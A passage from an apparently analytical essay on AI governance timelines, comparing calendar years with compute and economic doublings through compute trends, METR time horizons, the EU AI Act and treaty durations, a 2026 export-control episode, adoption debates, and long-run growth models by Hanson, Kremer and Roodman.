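The figure for chips comes from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It covers the period since 2024 and is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant and says they may reflect a lull between chip generations. The figure measures additions to the world's computing capacity, not the total, which passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*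 (2026). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and most old chips stay in use, the total will eventually grow at about that rate too.

Better software adds to these rates. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress, personally guesses that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold software gain makes effective compute grow fiftyfold a year and double every 2.1 months. The ends of Ho's range give doubling times of 3.6 and 1.5 months, so ten doublings could take between 15 months and three years.

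The time horizons of AI models, the length of task they complete half the time, are also growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, in under ten months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* had put that milestone in 2029 even without a compute slowdown.

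The pace of this trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates how hard a task is from the time skilled people need for it, and some of those times are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

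But even a well-measured doubling time can change. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, extending a trend of slightly fewer than two doublings a year and adding a little in case it was speeding up. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for the model before it. The estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

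### Chips, power and money

Training compute has grown fivefold a year because developers use more chips, use better chips and train for longer. Training time is likely to stop growing first. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Training runs for leading models should reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months, unless developers compensated, for example by using more chips at once.

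The cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.5-fold, so most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of the money must now come from outside the businesses that build data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

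The leading AI companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. For new capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise by about 68% a year. At that rate, annual AI spending would match world output, which is somewhat over $100 trillion, in about nine years.

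Long before then, either growth in compute would slow or the economy would have to grow much faster. In the long run, the number of compute doublings the world can afford therefore depends on economic growth, although compute and the economy can grow at very different rates for several years. If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would double training compute every 1.7 years, and the ten doublings in the example would take 17 years instead of 4.3.

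Electricity is another limit. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. Without gains in energy efficiency, ten doublings of capacity would need about 10,000 gigawatts, roughly three times the world's average electricity output today. Chips are becoming more efficient, so the real requirement would be lower, but suppliers would still have to build power plants and grid connections.

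Construction has kept up so far. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the current largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. But a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will exist in 2028 is already planned or under construction. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, only 1.3 doublings more than Colossus 2.

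Slower compute growth delays the calendar deadline, so governments could gain time by restricting chips or large training runs. Some laws and company policies already set thresholds in compute. These limits would gain less time if software keeps improving quickly, because developers could reach the same ability with the compute they already have.

### What one doubling buys

The rate of software progress is the hardest part of effective compute to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on what it costs to run open models. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4.5-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest of the three estimates, based on how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's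 ability falls. Ten doublings of efficiency would take 6.3 years at threefold a year and 20 months at sixtyfold.

Most such estimates rest on little data because companies seldom publish how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held, efficiency would rise fivefold every month, or 244 million-fold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled how AI might speed up its own development and found that the rate of efficiency progress contributed more uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

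The formula for effective compute also treats software and hardware as separate factors, but they may be linked. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the progress credited to new algorithms could therefore come from running a few old ones at larger scale. If so, a slowdown in training compute would slow software progress too, and each doubling of effective compute would take longer than the hardware figures suggest. However, the experiments stop at least five orders of magnitude short of 10^23 operations, and Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress.

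Comparing ability with effective compute also risks circular reasoning, because researchers usually infer efficiency gains from improvements in ability that extra training compute does not explain. Effective compute will therefore track ability fairly well whatever the true relationship is. A fairer test compares physical compute with ability, measured on a scale that does not assume how ability grows with compute or time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to place models and tests on such a scale.

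Epoch AI's own capabilities index, which also combines many tests, gives the logarithmic view mixed support. As the view predicts, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while compute grew exponentially. But that month OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and models without this ability had gained only six points a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the gain per doubling rose from 2.6 points to six. A planner who had set a deadline in compute doublings before reasoning models appeared would have underestimated the progress per doubling by more than half.

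Equal steps on a scale may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's horizons are well past 30 minutes, so the steady trend of recent doublings is better evidence of real gains than the early doublings were.

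Progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted for that reason. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

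How much this matters to a safety planner depends on the danger. Finding software flaws resembles the checkable work on which models improve fastest, so the benchmark trend is a reasonable guide to when AI could carry out serious cyberattacks. Running a company or a long political campaign takes judgement about goals that nobody can check automatically, and the same number of compute doublings may bring much less progress on these tasks.

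## The case for calendar years

A US president serves a four-year term whatever the economy or the AI industry does. If the compute used to train leading AI models kept growing at its present pace, it would double nine times during one term, to about 600 times its starting level. In the five years between European Parliament elections, it would grow more than 3,000-fold.

People who measure governance windows in calendar years accept that the danger may well follow compute, but argue that planners also need to know how long a law or treaty takes to make, and most of that time goes on work people do at human speed. Legislators have to read a bill, hear objections and find a majority. Courts give both sides time to prepare and let the loser appeal. A new inspector may need years of training before she can judge a company's safety tests, and voters need time to notice a problem and argue about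 it. Judges don't read faster just because the economy produces more, though Robin Hanson expects social change to keep pace with the economy.

Some of the delay is also deliberate. Many countries fix election dates so that the people in power can't choose a date that suits them. Governments hold consultations so that the people a rule would burden can learn of it and object. A government could act sooner by dropping these steps, but people would then have less reason to accept its decisions, even in a richer economy.

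### A century of change in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest version of this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year models become about ten times more efficient to run and companies have about 2.5 times as much compute to run them on. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

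In their model, a century of progress in a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel hinder one another. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they assume a 10,000-fold increase. Even their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches the human total. Their argument about institutions depends only on technology moving much faster than the people who govern it, not on these exact numbers.

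To show what that would be like, they squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

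If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people and many institutional schedules would not speed up, so they offer a second version of the thought experiment. In it, technology advances between 1925 and 2025 as it really did, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, which leaves them a tenth of the usual time to understand each new development.

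Parliament would then sit as often in a calendar year as before, but it would face ten times as many developments. In one four-year term, it would have to deal with forty years of technical change. A planner who allows seven years for a new law because the last one took seven could still be too optimistic, since legislators might have to handle several such laws at once.

Counting economic doublings could miss much of this pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes, before counting what robots and AI workers add. Without that extra output, the economy might double little more than once in a decade that brought a century's worth of new weapons and political problems.

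### What can wait for better AI

A critic could say that all this preparation is unnecessary. If advanced AI does not share human aims and takes over, no other preparation will matter, and if it does share them, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more on conventional research now. They also expect nanotechnology and tools for altering people's preferences to come late, so a few specialists are enough for now.

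Other problems would arrive before more advanced AI could help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control the more advanced AI that everyone else hoped to rely on. New weapons and highly persuasive AI might also arrive before that help is available.

Some chances to act will also disappear before advanced AI can help. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, so what diplomats agree now could still apply during a period of very fast growth. Officials and company heads tend to hold their posts for years, so today's appointments and elections partly decide who will be in charge then.

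One such opportunity exists only while nobody knows which country will first build AI far more capable than people. The United States and China could agree today that whichever does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one country has built such AI, it has little reason to sign. Compute may predict when that will happen better than the calendar does, but the two governments would still need calendar time to negotiate.

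The case for starting early is therefore much stronger for treaties and appointments than for research that later AI could quickly redo. This conclusion rests partly on MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgement that even far more capable AI would not necessarily make negotiations much faster. Past laws and treaties give some idea of how long people take to reach agreement without AI.

### How long laws and treaties take

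The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Governments and the European Parliament negotiated for more than three years. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind it. The EU published the final text in July 2024. The last rules will apply on 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

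That date is the result of a recent delay. Under the original law, most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028. One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked technical standards for complying with the rules. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and then a later one. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

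The EU passed the delay in about seven months, compared with 39 for the original law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament approved it in mid-June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced, and the national governments followed by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The institutions moved fast with the August deadline weeks away, but they only had to agree to postpone the difficult rules. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had only given itself more time.

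International treaties vary even more. The table measures each treaty from the first formal talks or draft texts to its entry into force, and the AI Act from proposal to full application. It converts the years into doublings at today's rates of one economic doubling every 22 years and one doubling of training compute every 5.2 months.

| | Period | Years | Economic doublings | Compute doublings |
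|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer Space Treaty** | June 1966 to October 1967 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 3 |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty** | October 1958 to October 1963 | 4.9 | 0.22 | 11 |
| **Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer** | January 1982 to January 1989 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 16 |
| **EU AI Act** | April 2021 to August 2028 | 7.3 | 0.33 | 17 |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | March 1980 to April 1997 | 17.1 | 0.78 | 40 |

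All five fit within a single economic doubling, so a planner who thinks in economic doublings could easily conclude that there is time for any of them. In compute doublings the same durations look alarming. Seventeen doublings would make training runs more than 100,000 times larger between the proposal and the day the whole law applies. (Forty doublings would make them about a trillion times larger, which limits on money and electricity make very unlikely in 17 years.)

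The conversions also change whenever the growth rate does. If the economy began doubling every month and legislators kept working at the same pace, a law like the AI Act would take as many years as before, but those years would contain 87 economic doublings instead of a third of one. A planner who had recorded "a third of a doubling" as the time a major law needs would then allow only about ten days.

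These durations are not minimums, though. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about a nuclear test ban for nearly five years, mostly over inspections. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and settled the text in under two weeks. Most of the delay had come from disagreement, which faster drafting would not have removed. Work also continues after a treaty takes effect. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons only in 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

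The table also leaves out failures, which makes treaties look quicker than they are. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and thirty years later it has still not entered into force.

Hanson ties the pace of social change to how fast the economy grows, not to its size. World growth has been fairly steady since 1950, so his view predicts no great speed-up in lawmaking over these decades. That fits the record, in which lawmaking has hardly sped up while the world economy has grown several times larger. The record supports measuring lawmaking in years at today's growth rates, but it can't show what would happen if growth became much faster.

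### Nineteen days in June

Governments can also act without passing a law. On June 2, 2026, a White House executive order set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out any compulsory licence, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a compulsory licence on one company.

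The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Since the company couldn't check its users' nationalities at scale, it had to shut the models down for everyone. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were back on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

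The episode lasted 19 days, or about an eighth of a compute doubling. It shows that a government can stop a leading AI model in much less time than any of the durations in the table. Legislatures can also act quickly, so planners would be wrong to assume that every government response takes seven years. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over covid.

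But the June order was quick partly because it relied on earlier, slower work. Congress had passed the underlying export-control statute in 2018, and the department already had licensing staff and a procedure for writing to individual companies. The government was in a weaker position where it lacked that preparation. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, officials could in principle have placed the models on the list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

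The order also left unclear what a company must do to avoid another one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government has not published the order, so other developers cannot tell which capabilities or safeguards matter. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lawyers also dispute whether the department had this power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law lets officials decide who may merely use a model.

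Courts could take years to answer that. In 1995 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government over export controls on encryption software, and a federal appeals court ruled on his case in 1999. A lawsuit that long could not check an order that lasts 19 days, so officials using emergency powers at this speed would mostly have to restrain themselves.

A month before the order, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) when such measures are justified. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harm nobody has yet seen, restricts people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order bypassed Congress and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release, like the scheme of June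 2, a fairly modest step, but they warned that governments relying on such restrictions would keep demanding more.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions achieve much. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They argue openly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

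Emergency powers are therefore most useful for short delays. Governments still need rules for what counts as safe, who checks, and what happens to a company that fails. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to make these decisions before AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution arrives, because nobody can yet know which rules it will require. The paper considers a real possibility of such AI within ten years enough reason to begin.

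### Whether AI could speed up governments

AI could shorten some of this work. Officials could use it to draft bills, compare thousands of consultation responses or find contradictions between a new rule and old ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI diplomats might broker deals that human negotiators would miss. Since developers can make an AI system forget, two AI diplomats could exchange secrets, work out an agreement and keep only the agreement. AI might also verify or enforce a treaty, which would help with disputes over inspections like the one that held up the test ban.

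How much time this saves depends mainly on the steps that stay at human speed. Suppose a law takes T years, a share h of that time cannot be shortened, and AI does the rest k times as fast. Then

new duration = T × (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

The AI Act takes 7.3 years. If AI sped up half of that process tenfold and the other half stayed fixed, a similar law would take about 4 years (7.3 × 0.55). Even if the AI-assisted half took no time, the law would still take 3.65 years. Training compute would double about nine times in four years at its present pace, so the speedup would help but leave most of the problem unsolved.

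The one-half is only an example, and the true share can't be worked out from a timetable. Much of the time the AI Act takes is a transition period of about four years, which legislators chose so that companies and regulators could prepare. They could choose a shorter one if AI made compliance easier. AI is more likely to speed up work on the missing standards, because experts have to write and revise long technical documents. But those experts represent companies and countries with different interests, and they would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

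Faster tools can also create more work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes fields such as legal services, where competition is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many arguments, the judge has more to read. A ministry that asks for public comments could likewise have to read a million well-written replies.

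Before AI can make government faster, governments have to buy it and train staff to use it, which takes calendar time. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American officials in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. They recommend relaxing the purchasing rules, arranging secure access to future models and training staff now. They add that politicians may ignore good advice from AI, as many already prefer loyal advisers to impartial experts.

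MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest slowing the fastest period. Safety tests before release could slow development if enough countries required them. They think starting the acceleration earlier could help too. If researchers find many of the easy software improvements now, AI will have fewer left to make in a sudden rush later, and the peak will be more manageable. This might give institutions more time during the most dangerous years, but it would also bring those years closer, so institutions that aren't ready would be worse off overall.

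### Adoption at human speed

Another reason for counting in years is that the use of AI may spread only as fast as human institutions adapt. The best-known defenders of this view are Narayanan and Kapoor, whose 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. If they are right, society has longer to respond than progress in AI models suggests.

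They divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on speed. Products have to become reliable, users have to learn what they are good for, and firms have to reorganise. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their plants. US air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

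Narayanan and Kapoor stress that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT users first got models that reason at length, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, Narayanan said that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence that access and use differ than of how much people use AI now.

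On this view, much of the harm from AI comes when people put it to use, and each stage of adoption gives governments another chance to step in. A hospital regulator can wait until doctors want to rely on a system and then demand evidence. Governments would still have years to act after the first capable model, however many compute doublings had passed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, long enough for almost any of the laws and treaties in the table.

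Some dangers, however, can arise before AI is widely adopted. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power grid doesn't need a new business model or a regulator's approval. The period of danger from this kind of misuse depends on how soon attackers get the capability and how well others have prepared.

Dangers that arise inside an AI company could also come early. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops AI far beyond human ability in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers need experience from real use before they can make the next advance, so slow adoption also slows the technology. That seems plausible for a robot surgeon but less convincing for AI that does AI research, because the company can use the AI itself and change its working methods without waiting for anyone else.

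Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons since then makes their confidence harder to share. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow start is weak evidence that AI is a normal technology, since the effects of an unusual technology may also arrive gradually at first.

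The window is thus likely to be longest for AI in hospitals, courts and other regulated work, and much shorter for cyberattacks or AI that improves itself inside a company. Against misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery across society. This includes testing the computer systems of schools and power grids for weaknesses and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, at which the US government has a poor record. They estimate that restricting the most advanced models gains a few months at most, so hospitals and power companies would need most of their new defences in place before the restrictions began.

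## Whether past growth came in steps or accelerated continuously

The AI Act and the four treaties above each fit within one economic doubling because the world economy now takes about 22 years to double. For most of history a doubling took centuries or millennia, so the pace could change again. Planners' expectations should depend partly on whether past growth came in steps or accelerated continuously.

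On one view, the economy has passed through a few growth modes, long periods in which it doubles at a roughly steady rate, with fairly short transitions between them. On the other, growth has been hyperbolic, meaning that its rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If growth comes in modes, planners can use a roughly fixed conversion between years and doublings until the next transition begins, whereas under hyperbolic growth they would have to keep updating it as doubling times shrink.

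### Hanson's three modes

Robin Hanson made the case for modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He started from the economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, which go back to one million BC. There are no records of output from that long ago, but most people lived near subsistence, so population roughly indicates output. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with newer ones, including an estimate of about 10,000 people in two million BC. The resulting dataset had 54 points.

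His first model treats the world economy as a sum of separate economies, each growing at its own fixed rate:

output = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + A₄e^(g₄t)

At first the slowest-growing term is by far the largest, so it largely determines the overall growth rate. A faster-growing term starts out tiny and has little effect on the total for a long time, but eventually overtakes it. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve Hanson could fit, which reached infinity in 2004.

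Three of the terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious way of life. Hanson thought the model needed it only because a plain sum makes the industrial revolution too abrupt. He therefore tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which economists use to describe how far one thing can replace another:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

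When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is large, only the larger term matters, and the economy switches suddenly from one mode to the next. When a is close to zero, each term depends on the other and the transition is slow. Three terms combined in this way fit slightly better than the sum of four, with the same number of adjustable parameters.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, CES |
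|---|---|---|
| **Hunting** | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| **Farming** | 860 years | 909 years |
| **Unnamed** | 58 years | – |
| **Industry** | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) version, which Hanson preferred, the parameter *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

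In the CES version, the world was still partway between growth modes in 2000, and industry's contribution would not overtake the older mode's until 2020. This slow transition is why the CES version gives industry a doubling time of only 6.3 years when the economy was doubling about every 15.

A new growth mode should also exist on a small scale before it dominates. Hanson tentatively suggests organised science as the early form of the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double.

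To test both models, Hanson refitted them using only the data up to 1900. The sum of four terms, which he liked less, predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060.

### From two transitions to a third

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted how many times the economy had doubled in each era. The hunting population grew from about 10,000 to four million, nearly nine doublings.

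| Era | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunting** | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| **Farming** | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| **Industry** | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

Hanson's forecast of another 60- to 250-fold speed-up comes from the last column. He estimated the date from the doubling counts. If each era contains a similar number of doublings, the next transition is overdue. He also compared the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which by his count doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. On that comparison, the transition would come around 2075.

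Three eras contain only two transitions, which is very little to base a forecast on. Hanson's paper put the next transition anywhere from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on which earlier era he took as a guide. Three of the dates had passed by the time he revised the paper. He acknowledged that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

But the growth rates also depend heavily on the choice of curve. With the sum of four terms, the next doubling time could be from 18 days to four years. With the CES version, it is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson's published forecasts changed accordingly. In June 1998, he gave a range of one month to four years in a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. By May 2000, his estimate was about two weeks, and the abstract of a later version says that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

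The CES forecast looks precise because its two speed-ups, 246-fold and 144-fold, happen to be similar. But two are too few to estimate reliably how much such speed-ups usually vary. If they all come from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from growth half as fast as industry's to growth about 68,000 times as fast.

Hanson gets a third speed-up, of about 150-fold, by treating animal brain growth as a mode that came before hunting. That narrows the interval to between 40-fold and 760-fold. This would be a useful forecast if brain size were a fair substitute for economic output, but he concedes that the two are not directly comparable.

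Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but his equations include no such threshold. Taken literally, they imply that industry already existed two million years ago and was too small to notice. David Roodman, an economist who studied long-run growth at Open Philanthropy, objects that the model doesn't explain how the state of the economy at one moment leads to its growth at the next.

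### Growth that rises with size

The economist Michael Kremer developed a simpler explanation for hyperbolic growth in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. In a poor society, better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas, so a larger population should grow faster. According to DeLong's account at Equitable Growth, Kremer found that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population until 1950. The doubling times below are calculated from the figures in that account.

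| Period | World population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 BC to 1000 BC** | 4 million to 50 million | 2,470 years |
| **1000 BC to year 1** | 50 million to 170 million | 570 years |
| **Year 1 to 1000** | 170 million to 265 million | 1,560 years |
| **1000 to 1500** | 265 million to 425 million | 730 years |
| **1500 to 1750** | 425 million to 720 million | 330 years |
| **1750 to 1850** | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 140 years |
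| **1850 to 1950** | 1.2 billion to 2.5 billion | 94 years |

The doubling time falls greatly over the whole period, but it nearly triples after year 1. Fitting any smooth curve means treating that reversal as noise.

The mathematics needs only one equation. If Y is output and a and b are positive constants, hyperbolic growth means that

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b, which rises as the economy gets larger. (If b were zero, the rate would be constant, as in ordinary exponential growth.) To find how long one doubling takes, rearrange the equation and integrate from Y to 2Y:

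T = ∫ dY ÷ (aY^(1+b)) = (1 − 2^(−b)) ÷ (abY^b)

The next doubling starts from 2Y instead of Y. Putting 2Y into the formula multiplies the result by 2^(−b), so each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last. If b is 1, each takes half as long. Writing r for 2^(−b), the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

T × (1 + r + r² + r³ + ...) = T ÷ (1 − r)

This number is finite because r is less than 1. For example, if each doubling takes half as long as the last, all of them together take twice as long as the first. The economy would therefore become infinitely large by a fixed date. The same equation puts that date 1 ÷ (b × g) years away, where g is the present growth rate. AI Impacts, whose own fit implies a b of 0.5 to 0.75, gives about 200 years for an economy growing at 1% a year, which matches the formula when b is 0.5.

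In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues drew attention to hyperbolic growth by fitting a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population figures. The curve implied that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they probably meant as a joke.

Roodman studied the pattern more rigorously in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data. He built random shocks into the growth process, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. Using estimates of output since 10,000 BC, he found that b is about 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

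Roodman explained the results for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). When he ran the model from 10,000 BC with different random shocks, one simulated economy took off by 3000 BC and others had not taken off by AD 5000. When he started it from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69.

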